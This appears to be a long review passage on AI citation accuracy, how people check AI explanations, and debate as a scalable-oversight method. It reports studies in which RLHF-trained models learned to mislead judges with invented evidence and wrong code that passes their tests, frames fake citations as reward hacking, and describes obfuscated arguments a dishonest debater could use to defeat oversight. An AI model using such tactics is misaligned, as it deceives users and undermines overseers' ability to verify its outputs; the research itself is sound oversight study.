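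Two of the ten were deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports. Their combined rate was 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary web search. Most of the agents' links came from Google's agent, which had a rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than six of the eight ordinary models, so the combined rate doesn't show that research agents in general are worse.

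### Audits of support

Real sources often fail to support the claims they accompany. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,863 citations by AI agents working on biomedical questions and found that only about 0.7% were fabricated, but 15.9% of the real ones did not support their claim. A language model, itself one of those under audit, judged support from each paper's title and abstract, so it may have rejected some papers whose support was in the main text. Still, the gap between the two figures is large. *When fluency outpaces provenance* notes that SourceCheckup, an evaluation of medical answers, similarly found that valid links did not ensure fully supported answers, even from models that retrieve documents before writing.

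Some citations point to real sources that have nothing to do with the subject. *BizSage* (2026) reports that about 40% of the valid citations from one research agent, InternAgent-1.5, came from unrelated fields. The paper was promoting a rival system, which is a reason to treat the figure with some caution.

The largest audit of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. All the broadcasters used the same 30 core questions, and some added local ones. The journalists found a significant issue, meaning one that could materially mislead the user, in 45% of answers. They found a significant sourcing problem in 31% and a major accuracy problem in 20%.

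The 31% is not comparable with the 15.9% from the biomedical audit, because it counts whole answers rather than citations and includes answers with missing sources. Gemini also raises the figure considerably, with a sourcing failure rate of 72% in the full EBU and BBC report, compared with below 25% for each of the other products. The journalists tested free versions in mid-2025, and their employers have a stake in how chatbots treat their reporting, but the published examples are specific enough for readers to judge for themselves.

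In a smaller test, Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots every day for a month for the five most important news events in Québec, with a link for each. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* reports that he collected 839 links. Only 311 led to an actual article, and 142 of those articles matched the chatbot's summary. That is about one in six of all the links, although one person judged whether the summaries matched.

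### Correct and faithful citations

Suppose a model has learned in training that the capital of Germany is Berlin. It retrieves some web pages, answers "Berlin" from memory, and cites a page that agrees. Wallat and colleagues call this citation correct because the page supports the statement. They would call it faithful only if the page had also had a causal effect on the statement. The Berlin citation is what they call a "post-rationalization", though the reader would see the same answer and link if it were faithful.

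To find out whether this happens, they tested Command R+, which the company Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. They gave the model questions from real users, each with five Wikipedia passages, and it wrote answers with citations. They then took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and ran the question again. The phrase asserts nothing, so a model that cites passages for their content should have no reason to cite the altered passage.

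When the phrase was in a random passage, the model cited that passage in 12% of the cases where it repeated the original statement (116 of 936). The rate rose to 57% when the model had earlier judged the passage relevant but had not cited it, and to 55% when the model had cited the passage for something else.

The paper overstates its result when it concludes that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. The 57% is how often the model cited a doctored passage in one of three conditions, and its rate of unfaithful citation in ordinary use could be higher or lower. The model may also have taken the answer from a genuine passage and then cited the wrong one, rather than answering from memory. The experiment does show that the model often placed citations by matching words. The researchers tested only a compressed version of this one model, and newer models may behave differently.

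A reader who opened a doctored passage would notice that it didn't support the answer. But word-matching will often lead to a passage that does, and then checking the source reveals nothing wrong. This is harmless if she only wants to know the capital of Germany, but it matters more when sources disagree. Suppose a model has learned in training to call a drug safe, retrieves five trials, and cites the only one that found no harm. She opens that trial and sees that it supports the claim, but doesn't learn about the other four. If the journal later retracts the trial, she might expect the model to change its answer, but it probably won't.

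Research agents can put further steps between a source and the citation. In the agents that *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines, one component makes a plan, others search and write short research notes, and another writes the report from the plan and the notes. This last component may cite a page it never received, using a citation that came with a note. If the note misreports the page, the report can match the note and still be wrong about the source.

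### Remedies and their errors

Dead links are the easiest problem to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether a link opens and let them correct their own answers. The share of links confirmed as broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to below 1% for the other two. The tool could not classify another 10–20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged. This remedy does little for the failures in the biomedical audit, because a working link can still lead to an irrelevant page.

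Programs that look for invented references in papers make many more mistakes. Badalova and Mayr tested five such programs on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked every reference by hand and found 33 to be invented or otherwise faulty.

| Program | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) |
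| CheckIfExist | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) |

HalRef, designed for papers in one particular format, flagged real references slightly more often than faulty ones. Even RefChecker would be hard to use where invented references are rare. If four of 1,000 references were invented, roughly the rate on arXiv, it would probably catch all four but also flag about 500 real ones. The test was small, and false alarms may be less common in other documents, but an editor would still need to check the flagged references by hand.

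Quoting the exact passage makes support quicker to check, because the reader doesn't have to search a long page for it. This could help a good deal, since only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to Reeves (2026) in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*. A simple text search can also confirm that the quoted words are on the page, which would expose invented quotations. The planted "Emperor penguin" would still pass, because the search doesn't check whether the words support the claim. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes that research agents link every key claim to specific evidence and also show where sources contradict each other. In the drug example, the reader would then learn about the four trials that found harm.

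Retrieving documents before writing makes faithful citations possible but does not guarantee them. If a system writes its answer first and searches for sources afterwards, the sources cannot have influenced the answer. Some systems retrieve documents, write from them, and then search separately for sources to cite, which has the same defect. Command R+ retrieved documents first and cited from those same documents, but it still cited the doctored passages.

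Automatic support checkers are usually language models that read a claim and its source and decide whether the source supports the claim. Zhang and colleagues note that model judges tend to favour answers because of their position or length, or because the judge wrote them. Random mistakes can also inflate the measured failure rate when most citations are good. If the judge in the biomedical audit wrongly rejected 10% of supporting papers and wrongly accepted 10% of the others, it would report a true failure rate of about 7.4% as 15.9%. An audit that relies on such a judge therefore needs a sample of human judgments to correct its figures.

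Even a perfect check that a source supports a claim would not show whether the system relied on that source. Wallat and colleagues suggest changing the relevant information in the cited document and asking the question again. If the model relied on the document, it should either change its answer or reach the same answer by another route, such as a different document or its memory. So a changed answer is good evidence that the document mattered, but an unchanged one is hard to interpret without looking inside the model. A developer can run this test on a sample of questions, but someone reading a finished answer usually can't.

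## How people judge and use the reasons AI systems give

A quotation or a checkable step is useful only if somebody checks it. The person checking is usually a reader with a few minutes and little knowledge of the subject. Researchers have run many experiments on what such readers do with the reasons a system gives them.

### Three ways to measure an explanation

Researchers can ask people what they think of an explanation, such as how clear or trustworthy they find it. They can also test whether it helps people predict what the system will do in a new case, or whether it leads people to accept more of the system's right outputs and reject more of its wrong ones.

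An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. An applicant who learns that a lender refuses everyone with debts above 45% of income can predict its decisions, but she still doesn't know whether those people would have defaulted. People may also like an explanation and agree with the system more often without making better decisions. In the invented example below, a system gives 100 answers, 70 of them right, and a reader accepts or rejects each one.

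| What the reader sees | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 50 | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Answer with a persuasive explanation | 62 | 22 | 84 | 70 |
| Answer with an explanation she can check | 62 | 5 | 67 | 87 |

The persuasive explanations lead her to accept 24 more answers, but 12 of those are wrong, so she makes no more correct decisions than before. A company that tracked only acceptance would count this as a success. She could also have made 70 correct decisions by accepting every answer unread. Many researchers therefore look for complementary performance, where the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

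### The argument from verifiability

Complementary performance is rare, and Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, offer a simple reason for this. Their argument has three premises:

1. A person improves on the system's decisions only if she overrules it in the right cases.
2. To pick those cases, she has to be able to tell whether a particular output is correct, with less effort than it would take to solve the problem herself.
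3. Most explanations describe how the system reached its output, which seldom shows whether the output is correct.

They conclude that an explanation improves joint decisions only to the extent that it makes the output easier to verify.

In one of their examples, a system draws a path through a maze to show that it can be solved, and a person can check the path by tracing it. If the path crosses a wall, it is wrong, but there may be another way through. In their contrasting example, a system classes a film review as positive and highlights the sentence that most influenced the classification, which praises the special effects. The review does contain that sentence, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The person has to read the whole review to find that out, which is the work the system was supposed to save her.

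Even an inaccurate system can help if its answers are easy to verify. Fok and Weld imagine someone who labels 80% of images correctly, assisted by a system that is right 10% of the time. If she can always tell when the system is right, she can use its answer in those cases and her own in the rest, which raises her accuracy to 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8).

As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. In eight of them, people and systems together did better than either alone. In three of those eight, this happened even when people saw only the system's recommendation and its confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. The other five are exactly the tasks whose explanations Fok and Weld class as enabling verification. The match is striking, but they classified the tasks themselves after the results were published, and some of their classifications are debatable.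 For example, they count written rationales as enabling verification for trivia questions but not for logical reasoning.

The second premise is also too strong. A photographer who knows that her camera's automatic exposure fails in snow can override it there without checking any particular setting. Fok and Weld use this example themselves, and they accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time where a system fails. Their claim that faithfulness hardly matters applies only to a single decision. An explanation that meets their standard may, like a proof, contain nothing true about how the system reached its answer.

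### Explanations of wrong answers

Fact-checking should suit this argument well, because the right passage can settle a claim. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 crowdworkers 20 claims each, half of which were false. Other crowdworkers had written the claims to be hard to judge. One group of 16 saw only the claims. Each of the other four groups also saw either ten Wikipedia passages, a short ChatGPT explanation based on those passages, both, or ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim. ChatGPT's explanations gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

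| What people saw with the claim | Their accuracy when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Their accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people who read ChatGPT's explanation were right 74% of the time, about the same as the 73% for people who read the passages, and they took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. They would have scored slightly higher by adopting ChatGPT's verdict every time. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they did worse than people who had seen no evidence.

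People shown arguments for both sides were less likely to be misled by ChatGPT, but they were also less accurate when its single explanation would have been right. Adding the passages to the explanation brought no significant gain, although a moderate one might not show up in groups of only 16 people. Readers who saw only the explanation most often caught mistakes because ChatGPT had contradicted itself, for example by calling a claim false and then giving facts that supported it. The model was GPT-3.5, and newer models probably contradict themselves less often, so readers would have their best clue less often.

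People can also miss an error that is in plain view. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. The researchers programmed a simulated AI to suggest replacements but overlook the key ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so people could have noticed the omission by comparing the list with the photograph.

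When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion and explanation straight away named the right ingredient to remove in only 8% of their answers, compared with 49% for people who had no AI. The researchers also tested three designs meant to make people think first, in which people had to ask for the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice before seeing it. With these designs, people named the right ingredient 27% of the time when the AI was wrong, and they copied its mistake 48% of the time, down from 64%.

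Across all the meals, however, these designs did no better than the simple explanations (57% and 56%), presumably because people lost about as much by rejecting good suggestions as they gained by rejecting bad ones. Those who trusted the AI more, or said they would like to use the system often, tended to do worse when it was wrong. A developer who chose a design by user ratings might therefore pick the one that leaves people most exposed to the AI's errors.

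Fok and Weld's condition therefore seems necessary for most single decisions, but it is not sufficient, because the reader also has to do the checking.

### Research that raises confidence in errors

One of the five successes on Fok and Weld's list is a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model did alone. The result seemed to show that ordinary conversation lets people supervise a model that knows more than they do. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the transcripts and suggests that part of the gain came from a simpler strategy, in which people answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest.

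A person can score higher than she or a model would alone by answering the questions she knows and copying the model's answers to the rest, without assessing any of its arguments. Suppose she knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and would score 55% overall by guessing the others. The model gets 65% right, both on the questions she knows and on those she doesn't. By copying the model only where she doesn't know the answer, she scores 79% (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.65). But if a better model correctly answers every question she knows, this strategy does no better than copying the model every time, and she catches none of its errors.

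On factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages than people who answered wrongly (4.5 on average, against 5.6), and those who sent none did best. This fits Recchia and colleagues' explanation but doesn't prove it, since people may talk longer about harder questions. The researchers found no such pattern on questions about long stories, which people had no time to read in full, so the explanation doesn't account for the gain there.

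In one experiment, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. They were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone (75%). People who also saw the model's arguments for both options were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the model.

For the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers and gave them far more time. Over several weeks, each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they read an answer by GPT-4, knowing that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

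GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. People with the list were right on 73% and those without it on 74%, so even after hours of research, neither group was more accurate than the model. The research increased their confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers, though by less than it increased their confidence in the right ones. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI.

Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Some increase in confidence would be reasonable, because a false answer is at least slightly more likely than a true one to run into contrary evidence. But if a search finds no contrary evidence for 95% of true answers and 90% of false ones, finding none should raise a 75% chance of being right only to 76%. A layperson searching for errors in an argument about surgery may well be in this position. Experts might do much better, and Recchia and colleagues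 warn that their results may not apply to experts or to stronger methods of oversight.

### Training on approval

In these experiments the models stayed the same while people judged them. In practice, developers also use people's judgments to train models, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affects the judges. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They then recruited 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students, who had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests.

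Training raised the judges' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, but the models' outputs were correct hardly more often. In the two versions of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41% to 65% and from 47% to 70%. For programs, that share rose by 18 points. The judges reported that the reading model selected or invented evidence and made consistent but untrue arguments. The programming model wrote harder-to-read code that passed the judges' tests even though it was wrong.

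The programming result was partly due to the experiment's design. In a pilot, Wen and colleagues found that students typically tried two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The reading result is harder to dismiss because in one version the reward came from a large public collection of people's preferences between chatbot answers, and nobody had designed it to have a particular weakness. Both models were far smaller than current ones and the judges had little time, so the size of the effect could be quite different today.

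The same reasoning applies to citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that people can't tell an answer that is sourced from one that only looks sourced unless they check. Training on people's preferences usually skips this check because it is expensive. The paper names the experiment by Wen and colleagues as the closest earlier result.

### Conviction as a sign of truth

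The evidence on how persuasive recent models are is much better. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people and AI systems argue for positions on British policy in text conversations. Listeners did not learn which kind of partner they had. The researchers measured how far listeners' agreement moved on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic.

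| Human persuaders | Points they moved listeners | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize. Their coaching involved practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place. In a separate experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21p, compared with about 7p for professional canvassers.

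The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to a similar length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better (R² = 0.89) than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75).

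Listeners' sense that their partner had made things up was almost uncorrelated with the share of the partner's claims that were false (r = 0.05). An automated system checked the claims, and its mistakes would have weakened the correlation, but they are unlikely to have hidden a strong one.

When the researchers contacted listeners again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. This is somewhat reassuring for political opinions, but less so for a patient who agrees to a treatment on the day she hears the argument for it, before the effect has had time to fade.

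The positions in these conversations had no agreed right answer, so the experiment doesn't show that AI argues as well for falsehoods as for truths. That comparison matters because being convinced is evidence for a conclusion only if true conclusions convince people more often than false ones do. In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, people sided with ChatGPT's explanation 87% of the time when it was right and 65% of the time when it was wrong. Since it was right on 78% of the claims, a reader's agreement raised the chance that it was right only to about 83%. If a more persuasive model won agreement 95% of the time in both cases, a reader's agreement wouldn't change the chance that the model was right.

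### Aids that do help

Some aids improve people's decisions, such as a path through a maze or a passage from a trusted source that states where Einstein was born. In both cases the reader already knows what a correct answer looks like, and checking it takes much less effort than finding it. The passage also comes from outside the model, so the model's errors cannot make it wrong.

Zhang and colleagues cite further successes in their work on fallible reviewers. William Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that model-written critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. In an exploratory study of graduate admissions, Ma and colleagues found in 2025 that people made better decisions when they used an interface for deliberating with a language model. In an earlier experiment, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their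 verdicts on single steps varied too much for the combined verdict to be reliable.

A critique can help by pointing the reader to the right place to look. GPT-4's lists of research questions may have failed because they often pointed to the wrong places. Experts who reviewed the lists for questions GPT-4 had answered incorrectly thought that only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer, and many of those would have taken a long time to follow up.

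How good the reader is without help also matters. Recchia and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, which found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. (The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction.) But where people were better than the AI at the task, the two together usually did better than either alone. As models improve, there will be fewer such tasks, at least for readers who aren't experts.

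In the experiment with the meals, thinking first helped people who enjoy mental effort more than those who don't, and it is a weak safeguard for readers who won't put up with it. More elaborate methods, such as having two models argue against each other, may do better. But Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any such method made human judges more accurate than simply reading the case for whichever answer a leading model preferred.

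## Debate in theory

Someone who cannot judge an AI system's argument alone may be able to do so with help from a second system that looks for mistakes in it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two systems against each other for this purpose, so that each gains by exposing the other's errors.

### The debate game

Papers on debate usually call the two systems Alice and Bob. Both see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss. Each debater chooses its own answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The game is a training method, so once the systems have learned to play it well, a user can take the opening answer and skip the debate.

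Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The two follow a single line of argument, rather than listing the merits of every destination, until one side can think of nothing more to say that would change the judge's mind. That line is evidence about all the others, much as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about which is better. This only works if, in the paper's words, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

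### Ten turns through 1,024 invoices

Suppose a company wants the total of 1,024 invoices, and the judge has time to look at only one. Alice says the total is £310,900. Bob has added up the invoices and got £310,000. Alice must now state a total for each half of the pile, and the two totals must add up to £310,900. At least one of these totals must be false, so Bob disputes a false one, and Alice splits that half in the same way. The dispute narrows to invoices 513–1,024, then 513–768, then 641–768, and after ten turns only invoice 700 is left. Alice has said it is for £1,150, but the judge looks at it and sees that it is for £250.

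Alice can't hide the extra £900 by moving it around, because however she divides a false total, at least one part is false too. If her total had been right, she could have given true figures at every turn, and whichever invoice Bob ended on would have matched her figure. The judge does ten additions and reads one invoice, and a pile of a million invoices would take twenty turns.

Bob's job is much harder than the judge's, because he has to know at each turn which half is wrong. Suppose he has seen only a bank statement showing that the company paid £310,000. He knows that Alice's total is false but has to guess where the error is. If she has put the whole error in one invoice, he will find it, on average, in one debate out of 1,024.

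### Which questions a debate can settle

Irving and colleagues also studied an idealized game in which an algorithm that runs in polynomial time replaces the human judge, like the verifier in an interactive proof, and the debaters have unlimited computing power. They proved that optimal play with polynomially many statements then decides every problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer using memory that grows polynomially with the length of the question, however long the computation takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. A computer can answer this with modest memory by exploring one line of play at a time, but there are astronomically many lines.

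| What the judge hears | When the answer is yes | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | The judge's algorithm accepts it | P |
| A statement from Alice | Some statement makes the judge accept | NP |
| A statement from Alice and a reply from Bob | Some statement makes the judge accept whatever Bob replies | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many turns | Alice has a winning reply at every turn, whatever Bob says | PSPACE |

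The proof is short because complexity theorists already knew that every PSPACE question can take the form in the last row. NP contains the questions whose "yes" answers have a proof the judge can check alone, such as the factors of 8,051. Most theorists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect trained systems to reach all of PSPACE. The result does show that, in principle, a weak judge need not limit what people can learn from a strong system.

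### The premises of the safety argument

The argument for trusting systems trained by debate rests on four premises:

1. If an argument is wrong, the opposing debater can find a flaw in it.
2. That debater can show the judge the flaw by narrowing the dispute to a small step.
3. The judge decides small steps correctly.
4. Training produces debaters that play well enough for honesty to win.

The hope that self-play can train good debaters comes mainly from Go and similar games, where it produced extremely strong systems. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory guaranteeing that self-play settles on optimal play. They describe a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to refute lies because they no longer meet any, so a debater that goes back to lying wins for a while. Real systems will also play only approximately optimally, so a proof about optimal play does not cover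 them.

Judges make mistakes even on small steps. People tend to accept an argument when they already believe its conclusion, so a debater has a reason to learn what its judge believes. Having several judges vote would cancel out some random errors, but not a shared prejudice. Small steps can also require unusual confidence. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) laid out honest arguments about physics problems as trees of subclaims. To favour the honest side, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single subclaim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unrealistic.

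Some flaws are hard to show to a judge. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in which one debater says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1,729. A judge who doesn't know what the lemma means might still manage to check one logical inference in it. But a radiologist who has seen 10,000 scans may be right to be 90% sure of a diagnosis and have no argument for it that a layperson could follow step by step. Barnes and Christiano think such cases greatly outnumber those where an expert can write out a checkable argument in reasonable time. Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding a debater who successfully argues that a question is too hard to settle. That would avoid some false verdicts, but debate would be useless if this argument succeeded too often.

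The premise that a debater can find the flaw has received the most attention from theorists, because a fairly simple strategy can defeat it.

### Flaws that neither side can locate

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, and fixed several problems along the way. For example, a dishonest debater could use an ambiguous word and choose its meaning later, so they let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that didn't know how the debate had continued. They had no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments. In these arguments for a false conclusion, both sides know that a step must be wrong, but neither knows which one.

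Fast tests can show that a whole number has factors other than 1 and itself without finding them. Suppose Alice claims that a number of several hundred digits is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. She divides the range of possible factors into intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows from the test that she is wrong about at least one interval, but he would have to factor the number to say which, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. Alice doesn't know which interval it is either. Bob is in the same position as when he had only the bank statement.

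The judge can't side with Bob whenever he says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say that about any long and correct argument. Rejecting all such arguments would sacrifice completeness, and accepting them all would sacrifice proof soundness. Random checks help little because most of them would miss a single error, as with the conference schedule.

Barnes and Christiano do not think the factoring trick would fool anybody for long, since the honest argument looks so different. They were more worried by their physics debates, where they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they were studying. To build one, a debater starts from an answer that may be false and picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer,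 and repeats the procedure on the subclaim. After enough repetitions, a debater defending a false answer has many false but reasonable-sounding claims to build on. The evidence consists of examples rather than a systematic test, but the method isn't specific to physics.

This undermines the PSPACE result for any debater with limited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate between such debaters can settle only questions in MA, a much smaller class. For a question in MA, a prover can write out a complete proof of a "yes" answer, and a verifier that can use randomness can check it in polynomial time.

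In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) accept something like this limit and design protocols that work within it. The honest side needs only polynomially many steps, even against a liar who uses exponentially many. One debater, Alice, writes out the whole computation, including the points where it calls for human judgment, and the other, Bob, may object to any step. The judge then settles only that step. Because Alice has to write out the whole argument, she can't hide an error in parts that nobody has worked out.

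The drawback is that somebody has to write the whole argument. For a large piece of software, Alice would have to document in advance how and why every part works. The judge can also face a lot of work when judgments vary. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) reproduces a version for uncertain judgments, in which the number of samples of the disputed step depends on K, a measure of how strongly small errors in single steps affect the result. For K = 1, the formula requires more than eight million samples, which is far more work than checking one invoice. The number does not grow with the length of the computation, and a practical version could probably use far fewer samples.

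### Prover-estimator debate

Another response is to stop asking Bob to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a protocol, first announced in 2025, in which Alice is the prover and Bob only estimates probabilities:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives his probability that the claim under debate is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into a few subclaims that together decide it.
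3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including for their combinations.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, and the result implies an answer to the original claim. Alice gains if that answer departs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it departs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate continues on it from step 2.
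6. In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of the random draw.

Suppose that Alice offers ten subclaims, exactly one of them is false, and neither side can tell which. In the older game Bob would have to guess. Here he can say that exactly one is false and give each a 10% chance of being false, which is consistent with his view that the main claim is false. Alice has to pick a subclaim where his probability is badly wrong, but nine times out of ten she picks a true one. He had given it a 90% chance of being true, so he is off by only ten percentage points. If she obfuscates in the same way in the next round, his error shrinks to about one percentage point, and she earns almost nothing.

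But a dishonest Bob can say the same about ten true subclaims. Alice knows that he is wrong about the main claim, but each of his estimates is off by only 10 points. The protocol therefore requires arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. If all ten subclaims have to hold, ρ is 10, because one error in an unknown place makes each subclaim only 10% likely to be wrong but the conclusion certain to be wrong.

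An argument from many studies can be much more stable. Suppose a claim about a drug holds if most of 99 studies support it, and 66 do. At least 17 of the 66, about a quarter, would have to be mistaken to overturn the majority, so ρ is about 4.

With this condition, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove completeness and proof soundness, the two properties of a good checking procedure. Completeness here means that if Alice can find a stable breakdown and answer all its subclaims, honesty guarantees her a certain minimum expected reward, whatever Bob does. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so her gain when Bob finally contradicts himself or the human judge outweighs her earlier losses. Proof soundness means that for every dishonest Alice, some opponent with not much more computing power can keep her average reward low. This holds even if her argument is unstable, so wrongly believing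 that an argument is stable can make a correct argument lose, but it does not let a false one win on average.

The guarantee covers only the average over a set of questions, so Alice may still succeed with a false answer to a particular one. It also applies to an equilibrium in which Alice fixes her strategy first and Bob finds the best reply. To show that a good Bob exists, the proof uses a procedure that nobody could run because it needs the true answers, so training would have to find him in some other way. The bound on his size also contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each level. With ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. An earlier preprint had an error in the main theorem. Three of the paper's authors found it and corrected it by changing the definition of stability.

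Beth Barnes, commenting on the announcement *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), was impressed by the formal work but did not think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The stability condition supports her caution, because the protocol rejects a correct claim if Alice knows only unstable ways to break it down. A mathematical proof is as unstable as an argument can be, since every step has to hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for such parts of an argument and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

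### A debate about sensitivity

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then works out how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in them, using a measure equivalent to ρ. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob draws a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more for the conclusion, and the debate moves to it. After d levels, a person judges the single remaining claim.

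In the drug example, Bob draws one of the 66 studies that Alice says support the claim. If the claim is false, at least 17 of them don't support it, so he has about a one in four chance of drawing one that doesn't. If Alice had said that 50 of the 99 studies supported the claim, a single error could have made it false, and Bob's chance of finding that error could have been as low as one in 50. A limit of 4 would rule out the argument with 50 studies.

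A false claim loses each debate with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 300 debates would expose the claim with 99% probability. These debates would need at most 300 human judgments, while a complete check with 99 subclaims at every level would need about 970,000. If each majority were as narrow as 50 to 49, reaching 99% probability could take more than half a million debates.

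Li and colleagues improve on the earlier guarantee. Their guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, and honesty is the best strategy for both sides whatever the opponent does. Bob also needs to know only how the argument fits together, not which subclaim is false.

But an honest Alice wins every time only if the judge never makes a mistake. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of true claims at random, Alice would lose at least one of 300 debates about 95% of the time. Allowing Alice a few losses would help her, but it would also help a liar who expects to lose only one debate in 64.

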